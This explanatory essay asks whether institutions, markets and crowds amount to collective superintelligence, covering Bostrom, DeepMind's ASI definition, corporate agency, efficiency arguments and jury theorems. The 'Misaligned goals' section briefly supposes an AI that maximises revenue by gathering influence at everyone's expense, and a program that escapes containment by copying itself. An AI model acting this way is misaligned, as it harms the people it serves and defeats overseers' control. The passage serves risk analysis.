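# Collective superintelligence: whether institutions, markets and crowds can act as a general intelligence, and what AI adds to them

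## What collective superintelligence means

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or make judgements, measured for the group as a whole rather than for its members. Juries, stock exchanges, research fields and government ministries all have some of it. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of the field's definitions, reports that several researchers speak of "negative" collective intelligence when a group does worse than one of its own members.

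The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "collective superintelligence" its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing system across many general fields. Some writers hold that large corporations already qualify, but Bostrom thinks any present-day collective would first need to be greatly enhanced.

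### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on limiting AI systems to human-level intelligence, quotes his definition of each.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Nick Bostrom imagines a software emulation of a brain running at ten thousand times biological speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). Four years is about 35,000 hours, and a ten-thousandth of that is three and a half hours. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, so its speed suits work that consists of thinking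 and helps less when it has to wait for an experiment to finish.

A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It suits tasks that people can cut into parts and work on in parallel. People can improve it by adding more intellects or organising them better.

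A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capability.

The three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do itself. But Bostrom also claims that each form could in time produce the other two, which would give all three the same indirect reach. A large enough scientific community might, for example, design a faster or better mind that could do what the community could not. The claim sets no time limit, so even if a civilisation might build a quality superintelligence in two hundred years, we learn very little from that about which problems it can solve this decade. Most of the dispute about institutions concerns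 such near-term problems.

Katja Grace, who wrote up the chapter for an online reading group in 2014 under the title *Superintelligence 5*, doubted that "collective" belongs on the list. She argued that a baker can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, and that being several bakers is a means to those ends rather than another way of being better. She also found three disadvantages of the collective route compared with the speed route. Someone has to be able to split the task, the parts have to communicate, which takes time and effort, and no single piece of work is finished as fast as a comparably sped-up mind would finish it. It seems to follow that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. Grace considered diversity as a counterexample, since groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but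 set it aside because one fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. That reply is less convincing for humans, because a person who has made a mistake tends to repeat it on the second pass, and a colleague with different training might not.

Grace could not find much evidence on how far adding people helps, and the comments under her post show how hard the question is to answer. Phil Goetz reported that, on four different lists of significant advances in science and technology, the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. One physicist said that a Nobel-winning first experiment on graphene had been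 fairly simple, while a publishable one a few years later required stacking pristine sheets and wiring them with extreme care. Goetz had not published his data, and another commenter pointed out that counts of discoveries are consistent with all of these explanations. The counts do, however, make it hard to believe that doubling the number of scientists doubles the results.

### A bar that moves

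Bostrom once excluded collectives from his definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field, from science to social skills. He argued that companies and the scientific community don't qualify. They can perform tasks that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

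By 2014 Bostrom accepted that a collective could count as a superintelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence, lists the collectives he had in mind: firms, gossip networks, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole. They fell below his threshold because he compares a single mind with humans, but a collective with the best current cognitive systems, which include other collectives. He explicitly ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century. He notes that humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors since prehistory, and allows that its present level might count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

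The growth he has in mind comes partly from institutions, which people invented and will keep inventing. In an answer that Edge published in 2009, he credited the norm against personal attacks in scientific argument, the scientific journal, anonymous peer review and the patent system with raising collective intelligence.

One participant in the reading group found the definition confusing, with good reason. If "superintelligent" marks one level of capability for a machine and another for an organisation, it is hard to see how the word is useful. If something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level, one should expect something similar once an organisation reaches it. Bostrom's "current" can also be read in two ways, and both have problems. If it means current at the time of asking, institutions that improve gradually can never become superintelligent, because the standard rises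 as they improve. If it always means the early twenty-first century, gradual improvement might well get them there, but the date is arbitrary, and a writer in 1700 with the same definition might have had to call us superintelligent.

Another participant replied that Bostrom's definitions are rough because his interest lies elsewhere. Wal-Mart and South Korea have far more generality and power to steer outcomes than any living person. They are unlikely, though, to become invincible against rival collectives or to improve themselves explosively, and that is what worries Bostrom. This seems right as a reading of the book. It leaves a gap, which a follow-up comment identified: the usual arguments for an explosion in machine intelligence do not seem to depend on the agent being software, so whoever expects an explosion from AI and not from organisations needs to explain the difference. (The commenter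 thought such explanations were not hard to come by.)

### DeepMind's fixed bar

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deal with the same problem by fixing the date, the size of the group and the time allowed. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They measure a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. Since the best individual can stand in for the group, a committee that makes its members perform worse does not lower the standard.

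Behind both definitions stands a formal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by adding up its performance over all computable tasks μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks weigh more than complicated ones. No one can compute K in general, and Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally. They take from it the idea of a continuum, on which AGI and ASI are regions far apart and need no exact boundary between them.

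The definition by Genewein and colleagues puts some numbers on artificial superintelligence (ASI). Human performance is a moving target because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, and in the extreme case humans could match any machine by first building an ASI and then asking it. To rule this out, the definition requires a system to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. The system should also need less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Against twenty thousand experts, it would have about a year to beat 200,000 person-years of work, and it would have to be able to do this for nearly any problem.

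They considered counting a system as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test, partly because it could set a much higher bar and partly because it could mislead readers into thinking people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no further thinking, they would still be needed to get outputs from the system that people find useful.

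The fixed bar is clearer than Bostrom's, and it has a consequence for human institutions. An ordinary firm or ministry cannot clear it, more or less by definition, since the thing to beat is an idealised version of the same kind of institution. If a human collective ever does clear it, the margin will have to come from what people have invented since 2010, and AI is the obvious candidate. The bar is also impossible to test directly. No one has ever assembled twenty thousand experts who were well coordinated in the sense required, and real groups lose a good part of what their members could do. A machine that outperformed an actual research field would have passed something easier. (The machine may itself be a collective: the definition allows for an ASI made of millions of copies, and groups of AI agents are one of the four routes to ASI that the DeepMind researchers discuss.)

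Other definitions set the same threshold with looser conditions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, defines it as far surpassing human capabilities across all domains and outperforming collective human expertise. The advantage can lie in generality, quality, speed or some other measure, so a system might qualify largely by being fast, whereas DeepMind's definition requires it to be both better and faster.

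### Crowds, markets and organisations

"Collective" covers groups that work in quite different ways, and it helps to sort them by how they combine what their members know.

A crowd combines separate judgements by a fixed rule, usually a vote or an average. The members need not talk to each other or even know the others exist. Someone outside the crowd has to ask the question and apply the rule.

A market combines people's judgments through a price. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens. If the price is 63 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 17 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Those who know more, or are more confident, can stake more. Observers read the resulting price as a probability. As with the crowd, someone first has to set the question, in this case by writing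 the contract.

Organisations divide a problem among people in different roles. Each person works on one part and passes the result on, and someone with authority settles conflicts between the parts. This is slower and more prone to distortion than taking an average. But an organisation can also do things that can't be done with an average or a price: decide which questions to ask, draw up a plan with a thousand dependent steps, and carry it out. People who compare a collective to a general intelligence mostly have organisations in mind, while much of the best-measured evidence for collective accuracy concerns crowds and markets.

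Real groups mix the three mechanisms, and a single company usually contains all of them. Boards vote, and firms buy from one another at market prices. According to an essay on Evonomics, even the most decentralised communities have concentrations of power, and successful networks create temporary hierarchies in a crisis to speed up their decisions.

### Latency and throughput

A group can be "fast" in two senses. Latency is the time from when a question arises to when the collective decides on it, and throughput is the number of questions or tasks the collective completes in a given time. Suppose a clerk needs an hour to settle a claim. Ten such clerks have the same throughput as one clerk who works ten times as fast, since both offices settle ten claims an hour. But a claimant with a single claim waits an hour in the office with ten clerks and only six minutes in the office with the faster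 clerk.

Grace gives a similar example, finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit faster than one. She says that how much faster depends on how much their times vary. If everyone needs exactly ten minutes, the group gains nothing. If finding the fact is pure luck, and every searcher has the same small chance of success each second, the first of the ten will on average finish in a tenth of the time, and the group does as well as the fast individual. Most institutional work is closer to the case without luck, because one step has to wait for another.

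In her other example, somebody steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain, and an employee moves to stop them. Target has, in a sense, responded at least as quickly as an individual would have, but the organisation did no extra problem-solving in that moment. Any intelligence it contributed went into the procedures and incentives that put an employee there, ready to act. Working those out might have taken months or years, and Target was probably much smarter about it than any one person would have been.

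A large organisation can answer thousands of familiar questions at once, each within seconds, because it has stored the answers in rules and training. A question that no rule covers may still take it months. The useful measure of its speed is how long it takes to answer a question that is new to it. Timing only an employee makes the organisation seem to think as fast as a human being, while timing only its procedures makes it seem barely to think at all. The scientific community in Bostrom's 1998 paper is hard to talk to for the same reason, since it has many stored answers but a conversation needs new ones every few seconds.

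### Generality, level and speed

The definitions above come apart along three lines, and a claim that some collective is superintelligent needs an answer on each.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, with examples ranging from a pocket calculator to a protein-folding predictor. A market that forecasts elections better than any pundit is a savant in this sense. Even repeated excellent results on one kind of task do not show that a group can handle other kinds, as a general intelligence could.

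Whether a group counts as superintelligent depends on how far it exceeds its members, and on which members it is compared with. Outperforming the best member is much harder than outperforming the average one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gathers studies that score groups separately from individuals, a comparison needed before calling any group superhuman. Bostrom sets his threshold for collectives far above outperforming individual members, and DeepMind's is higher than any real group has reached. A high level of collective intelligence also does not guarantee good choices. Bostrom points out that nothing in his definition makes a more collectively intelligent society better off or wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right.

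Speed also matters, both in how quickly a collective can answer a new question and in how many familiar ones it can handle in a given time. A collective can be broad and far more capable than any individual, as the scientific community surely is in most of its fields, and still take ten years to answer a question that has to be decided within days.

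## The argument that organisations and markets are already artificial intelligences

Bostrom and the DeepMind researchers put their thresholds above any institution that exists. Other writers set a lower bar and conclude that people have been building artificial intelligence for centuries, in the form of companies, government departments and markets. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anything that gathers information about its surroundings, processes it and acts on the result in pursuit of goals is an intelligent agent.
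2. Organisations and markets do this.
3. They are artificial, because people created them.
4. They are distinct from the people who make them up.
5. So organisations and markets are artificial intelligences.

Some people go further and argue that organisations outperform individual humans at a wide range of tasks, which would make them superintelligences, and that their goals differ from those of humanity, which would make them *misaligned* superintelligences. Each of these claims needs its own support, because a company could be an intelligent agent but no cleverer than its best engineer, or it could be very clever and have goals that nobody objects to.

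### Corporations as intelligent agents

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied the definition of an intelligent agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook to corporations. In slides with the same title, Kuipers went through the conditions one at a time. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, employ people and stand trial, so it is an agent. It obtains information, has goals, makes plans and carries them out, so it is intelligent (though probably not conscious in any human sense). The state creates it through a legal agreement, so it is artificial.

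Kuipers used Apple to show that a corporation is distinct from its people. Steve Jobs co-founded the company in 1976. It replaced him in 1985, brought him back in 1997 and replaced him again when he died in 2011. People are essential parts of a corporation, but it can replace them. But Kuipers said a corporation's intelligence is "only partly" distinct from that of its people, because corporate problem-solving is built from their thinking.

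That concession affects how much the argument can prove. The textbook definition is also not very demanding, since a simple program that plans a route and follows it meets most of Kuipers' conditions. The legal evidence does not settle much either, because a court can let a company sign a contract without deciding whether the company thinks. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, contrasts the view that a corporation is an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law" with the "realist" view that it develops interests and an identity of its own. Legislators and judges have mostly been less receptive to the realist view than theorists and sociologists have.

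### Danzig's comparison

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from how these systems process information. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes it in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. He counts something as intelligent if it takes in information, processes it in a way outsiders can't easily follow, and produces decisions or information of higher value. He thinks people's habit of comparing machines with a single human mind leads them to overlook markets and bureaucracies.

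Danzig argues that markets, bureaucracies and machines share two basic features. They are *reductionist*, meaning that each takes in the world only in a narrow standard format, such as prices, ticked boxes or digits. They are also *correlative*, meaning that they find patterns in these inputs, or check whether a case fits a pattern, without any account of what causes it. His historical example is Johannes Kepler, who spent four years trying to fit the orbits of the planets to a shape, and found that ellipses worked without understanding why. Isaac Newton supplied the cause about two-thirds of a century later. Markets never arrive at a causal explanation. They price wages, wheat and Rembrandts by the same procedure, with no theory of any of them. A junior official who applies a rule is in a similar position, though Danzig allows that senior officials can add some understanding of causes.

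Both features help explain why the systems are powerful and why they fail. A benefits office that knows a claimant only through her form can handle thousands of claims, but it will misjudge her if the form has no box for a fact that matters. Danzig thinks people mostly resent this. They complain that they can't understand the system, but its failure to account for their circumstances is usually the worse problem.

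The systems differ in how they get their data. In Danzig's words, markets seduce, bureaucracies command and machines scavenge:

- A market rewards people for finding things out, since a trader who learns of a bad harvest can profit by buying wheat.
- A state can order people to register their surnames and land, and to use standard weights and measures.
- A machine-learning system has no power of its own to pay or to compel. Its developers have to gather data that people produced for other purposes, or simulate it.

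This makes machines dependent on the two older systems. Danzig writes that US government agencies, particularly national security agencies, hold back the development of AI by refusing to share data, because officials gain power by controlling information. He argues that even a superintelligence would have no knowledge without data, and that to control people from day to day it would need enough information about them to manipulate their rewards and punishments.

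The comparison is good, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. Danzig compares bureaucracies and markets to knives and spoons, which suit different tasks. We want a disability office to give the same answer in April as it gave in March, but we want the price of wheat to move with the weather. Markets are generally good at setting prices and very bad at judging whether an applicant meets a legal standard, while bureaucracies have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. So neither looks like a *general* intelligence. A society that can pass each problem to the more suitable system is more general than either, but then we should be assessing the society, and someone still has to decide which system gets each problem.

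Opacity is also an odd criterion for intelligence, because a market does not become less capable when an economist explains a price movement. Danzig is right that people tend to call a process "just computation" once they understand it, but that only describes how people talk.

The paper's discussion of machines has aged worst. Ten months before the release of ChatGPT, Danzig used deep learning as his example and wrote that insight into causes remained "an exclusively human power". He could quote several experts in support. If AI systems can reason about causes, as their work increasingly suggests, they resemble markets less, because prices have not gained a similar ability.

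### The same facts without the intelligence

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe markets and bureaucracies much as Danzig does, but reject his conclusion. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) explains that a carmaker can buy batteries without knowing anything about lithium mining. It only needs the price, which summarises a huge amount of scattered knowledge that no one person could hold. Bureaucratic categories and opinion polls also compress what people know or believe, and large language models compress text. He thinks none of these systems is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf, and that describing the market as a giant reasoning machine is the same mistake as thinking a chatbot is a person.

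Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, developed this into a general account of large AI models. They call markets, bureaucracies and democracies *social technologies*, institutions that coordinate how people gather information and make decisions. These work by producing "lossy" summaries, which leave out detail that nobody can recover. Central banks, for instance, watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building. According to the paper, large models are also social technologies because they summarise and reorganise what people have written. The intelligence comes from the people, who can perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and invent new goals.

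In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that it matters who gains from a summary. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders needed standard grades to summarise the quality of grain so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to pass at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking grading scheme was cheating them. Describing the market as one big mind would hide this conflict, because both sides are part of the market.

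Danzig and Farrell largely agree about how a price or a form works, but they disagree about whether processing information is enough for intelligence or whether a system must also have beliefs and goals of its own. Farrell's stricter standard seems right for markets. It is less convincing for organisations, because a ministry has people who perceive, revise and set goals, and procedures for acting on their conclusions. The standard also suits an AI model that answers questions better than it suits one that developers have set to pursue a long task with tools. The 2025 paper allows that artificial systems could in principle become agents, but says that they are "very far" from the relevant human capacities. That claim was contestable at the time and has become harder to defend.

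### When a group counts as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a more exact way to ask whether an organisation has beliefs and goals. They say that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings when the two don't match. A group is an agent if its organisation gives it all three as a group. Its views must also be consistent enough to act on, which majority voting can't guarantee, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

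Many companies pass this test. A company's accounts and reports represent how things are, its budget and targets specify how they should be, and its managers have the authority to close the gap. A crowd whose guesses someone averages fails because it has no targets. Markets also fail. Efficient allocation of goods isn't a market's goal in this sense, because an inefficient allocation persists unless individual traders can make money by correcting it. So if an intelligent agent needs goals, the argument at the start of this section works for many organisations but not for markets.

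In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the parallel between organisations and AI systems. Both involve non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world, and both raise the question of whether a human is always responsible for what such an agent does. He tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporate entities, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, reports that he would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability for what it does. The reply objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding given present technical difficulties.

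Some philosophers doubt that a group is an agent in addition to its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. The dispute may not matter much for predicting what a company will do. We can often forecast a firm's response to a new tax without knowing who works there. That is a good reason to treat the firm as an agent when making such predictions, but it doesn't show how intelligent the firm is.

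### Versatility

Bostrom's early objection that firms and the scientific community are not intellects raises roughly the same question about agency. Under List and Pettit's conditions, a firm can qualify as an agent, but the scientific community does not, because it has no board or budget and no body that acts on its behalf.

Luke Muehlhauser, who has written on the risks of advanced AI, pressed Bostrom's other objection, that organisations do worse than a single brain in many fields. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an online forum post, quotes a conversation in which he said that organisations may be better than the median person at digging oil wells, but are not usually the best at composing novels, proving theorems or playing the stock market. He added that organisations share human limits because they consist of humans, whose brains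 have to fit in a skull, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

The post gives two replies. The first is that we should judge an organisation only on the skills its goals require, so a mining company need not write novels. By that standard, even a pocket calculator would be generally intelligent, since it has every skill its job requires. The second and better reply is that organisations have computers as well as employees, so their thinking is not limited to human brains, and those with money can buy more computers. This is even more true now than when the post appeared. But it changes the claim, because if a company is superintelligent because it runs a superintelligent AI, that is not evidence that companies were superintelligent before.

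Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* suggests comparing the two one ability at a time. (Arbital was an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) It rates corporations as superhuman on tasks that many people can do in parallel. A hospital, for example, can treat more patients, and more kinds of illness, than any one doctor could. On other tasks, it rates corporations anywhere from below human level to the level of a very able human.

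### Instrumental efficiency

The best-known technical objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two properties, both relative to an observer and to some domain:

- An agent is *epistemically efficient* if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It can be wrong about how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you can't know in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. If you could, it could make the same correction.
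- An agent is *instrumentally efficient* if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

An ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient at chess. If one of its moves looks silly, the person has probably missed something. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have this property relative to all of humanity and in every domain.

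Large stock markets come close to epistemic efficiency over short periods. Anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent monthly moves in the biggest American shares is almost certainly wrong. But a market only produces prices and does not choose between plans. To use Yudkowsky's example, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a design for a liquid fluoride thorium reactor so good that anyone proposing a rival must be either offering a worse design or overestimating its merits.

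Companies choose between plans, but often badly. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price commonly rises just after it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years. The error persisted because the investors had no way to profit from correcting it. Economic theory also doesn't predict that a firm will find the best strategy. If it did, it would also predict that we could get the best reactor humans can imagine by writing a clever enough contract with a firm. He concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

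The evidence about share prices is weaker than it looks. A rise shows that investors expected the company to do better, and they may have been wrong. Even if they were right, it was thousands of investors, another collective, who judged better than the company. The general point still holds, because historians and business writers often describe companies making obvious mistakes, and no one responds that the mistakes must have been secretly brilliant, as we would with the chess program.

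Two replies seem right to a degree. A commenter on the AI Impacts article about human groups observed that efficiency is relative. A firm may be inefficient compared with a market, which draws on many more people, but efficient compared with an individual. Most of us could not improve on a chipmaker's manufacturing process, and if we thought we saw an error in it, we would probably be wrong. By this standard, firms are superior to most individuals in their own domains, but the superiority Yudkowsky has in mind must hold against everyone in every domain.

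The other reply is that the threshold is in the wrong place. A commenter on the Arbital article argues that people who compare firms with AI rarely mean that firms are smarter than humans in *every* way. An AI could be dangerous or valuable well before it reached that point, and reaching it would not change the safety problem in any special way. The commenter thinks people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation than when they picture an idealised human, though neither picture is great. The respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends the concept as a short way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. That defence is fair if the question is whether firms are superintelligent, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether we can learn anything from them.

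### Speed and quality of thought

AISafety.info, a website that answers introductory questions about AI risk, argues that corporations come closest to the collective form of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and lack the other two, speed and quality. A company cannot write an operating system in one minute or play excellent chess at one second a move, however many people it hires. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented Einstein's theory of general relativity.

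Nobody can run the Einstein experiment, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose the quality of one person's idea is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a company asks *n* people for an idea and picks the best. The expected quality of the best idea grows roughly in line with 100 + 20√(2 ln *n*), though this formula gives values that are too high for small groups. The actual expected values are about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred, 165 for a thousand and 228 for all eight billion people alive. Going from one person to a hundred adds about 50 points, but going from a hundred to a thousand adds only about 15.

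In practice the gains would be smaller. The calculation assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues with the same training tend to think of the same things. It also assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that one professional commentator took for a mistake, as Danzig recounts. If a member of a Go-playing committee had proposed it, the others would probably have voted it down. So a company's best decision is limited both by what its staff can think of and by what its decision-makers can judge, and an AI could improve on both.

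The model leaves out specialisation, which is where organisations do best. A smartphone combines thousands of parts that different people know how to make, which is different from picking the best of a thousand people's ideas. No individual could design all the parts, however long they tried. Specialisation therefore gives organisations much more breadth than a person has, but it doesn't make any single step better or faster than a specialist could do it.

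### Misaligned goals

Some people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences want much stricter control of them. Others point out that corporations have coincided with a huge rise in living standards, and conclude that misaligned superintelligence can't be so bad. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what corporations' goals are, which is a separate question from how clever they are.

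AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the argument for expecting AI to have bad goals. It is easy to specify a goal that is useful for a while, but hard to specify a useful one that isn't disastrous when a powerful system pursues it to the end. An AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might make money for the company at first, and later gather enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone's expense. But many companies have been trying to increase their revenue for a long time, and they have not taken over the world. Either the argument is wrong somewhere, or companies lack something that such an AI would have.

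A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the relevance of profit per employee* argued from companies' fragility that either they aren't very good at maximising profit or profit isn't their goal. Another participant asked what was wrong with a profit of $48 billion. The reply was that world output was about $70 trillion, and that no large company had lasted for centuries, as even a mediocre state can. By these figures, the profit was less than 0.1% of world output. One would expect a superintelligence pursuing only profit to make more.

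There is also good reason to doubt that organisations are single-minded. Kuipers says that for-profit corporations have a clear goal, shareholder value, but rejects the common belief that it is their only responsibility. They may legally look after employees, customers and communities if they can justify it by long-term benefit to shareholders, which gives managers a lot of discretion. Government departments are even further from having a single goal. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of the US War Production Board, which had to balance the needs of the war against those of civilians. No formula could determine the right balance, and people at every level kept revising both the aims and the means, which is quite unlike how a machine maximising a number behaves.

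Institutions can do harm without having goals. A market that puts no price on carbon emissions, for example, can do great damage even while processing information about everything else extremely well. The problem is that its prices leave out the harm from emissions. Calling the market misaligned makes it sound as though it had intentions that someone could correct.

A more useful reaction to the analogy is to study how people have kept powerful organisations under control. Danzig thinks that governing AI will resemble the management of junior officials more than the certification of a machine. An agency trains and tests a new official, but then keeps reviewing her work, and widens or withdraws her authority as it gains experience of her. He also notes that rules tend to arrive after a disaster. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, and new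 financial regulation followed the crises of 2001 and 2008. (He warns that AI will leave less time for this.)

The AI Impacts article explains why such lessons may not transfer. Human organisations can't separate their software from their hardware, as an AI can, so a fence that keeps people in does little to stop a program from spreading. Their members also have human motives, and can refuse an order or report it to the police. The commenter who called efficiency relative had a narrower precedent in mind, in which people set limits in advance on an institution that could later outmanoeuvre them. National constitutions are probably the best-documented attempts, though another commenter on the article noted that they often fail.

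## Theorems on crowd accuracy and group consistency

The accuracy of a group's vote or average depends on how accurate its members are and how often they make the same mistakes. For simple rules, we can calculate exactly how much more accurate the group will be than its members, but only under assumptions that real groups partly meet. Other theorems address whether any rule for combining people's views can produce group views that are consistent with each other.

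### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that each member has the same probability, above one half, of voting correctly, and that the votes are independent, so whether one member is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

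If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% with 101, because in a large group the share of correct votes will almost certainly be close to 60%, and so above half. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98% of the time.

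The result reverses if members are right only 40% of the time, because majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the members have. A majority vote of three is then right 35.2% of the time and a vote of 101 about 2%, so asking one person would be better.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still be wrong together because something has influenced them all, so a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, and each juror then has a 70% chance of being right. In the other 10%, the evidence is misleading and each juror has a 30% chance of being right. A single juror is right 66% of the time overall. If the jurors' votes were independent, Condorcet's theorem would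 apply, and a big enough jury would almost never be wrong. But 101 jurors are right only about 90% of the time, and even a million can't do better, because in the other 10% of trials they all hear the same misleading evidence.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. In their theorem, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence supports the correct answer, plus half the probability that it supports neither answer. Considering only trials with the same evidence doesn't restore Condorcet's conclusion. The jurors' votes could then be independent, but in some trials the evidence is misleading, and jurors who see it are no longer right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and holds that realistic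 problems almost never satisfy both assumptions.

A possible exception is a group whose members each produce new evidence, like doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. Even then, something unusual about the patient might skew every test. So it matters a lot whether a new member brings new information or just another opinion about existing information.

Members also differ in ability. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. Matching her accuracy by majority vote would take about forty independent people who are each right 60% of the time. In the group of three, giving her vote more weight than the other two combined would restore the 90%, but only if the group knew who the expert was.

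The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe. On a panel of nine, a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty can change the verdict only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think he is innocent, which should make her less sure, and she might reasonably vote to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the panel could acquit a man whom all nine believed guilty. That outcome isn't stable, because each juror's reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely. But sincere voting by everyone isn't generally stable either. Many voters care about expressing their honest opinion, which probably makes the problem smaller in practice.

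These results give little support to the idea that a crowd is a mind. A hundred cheap thermometers together give a more accurate reading than one, for much the same reason, although they don't understand the weather. The theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on how the group votes. It can explain very high accuracy on those questions, but not general intelligence.

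### Page's identity for averages

Many questions call for a number rather than a yes or no. The social scientist Scott Page is known for an identity that applies when a group averages its members' guesses:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The group's squared error equals the difference between these two averages, 375 − 350 = 25.

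This always holds because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When we square these errors and average them, the cross term disappears, since the differences from the group average sum to zero.

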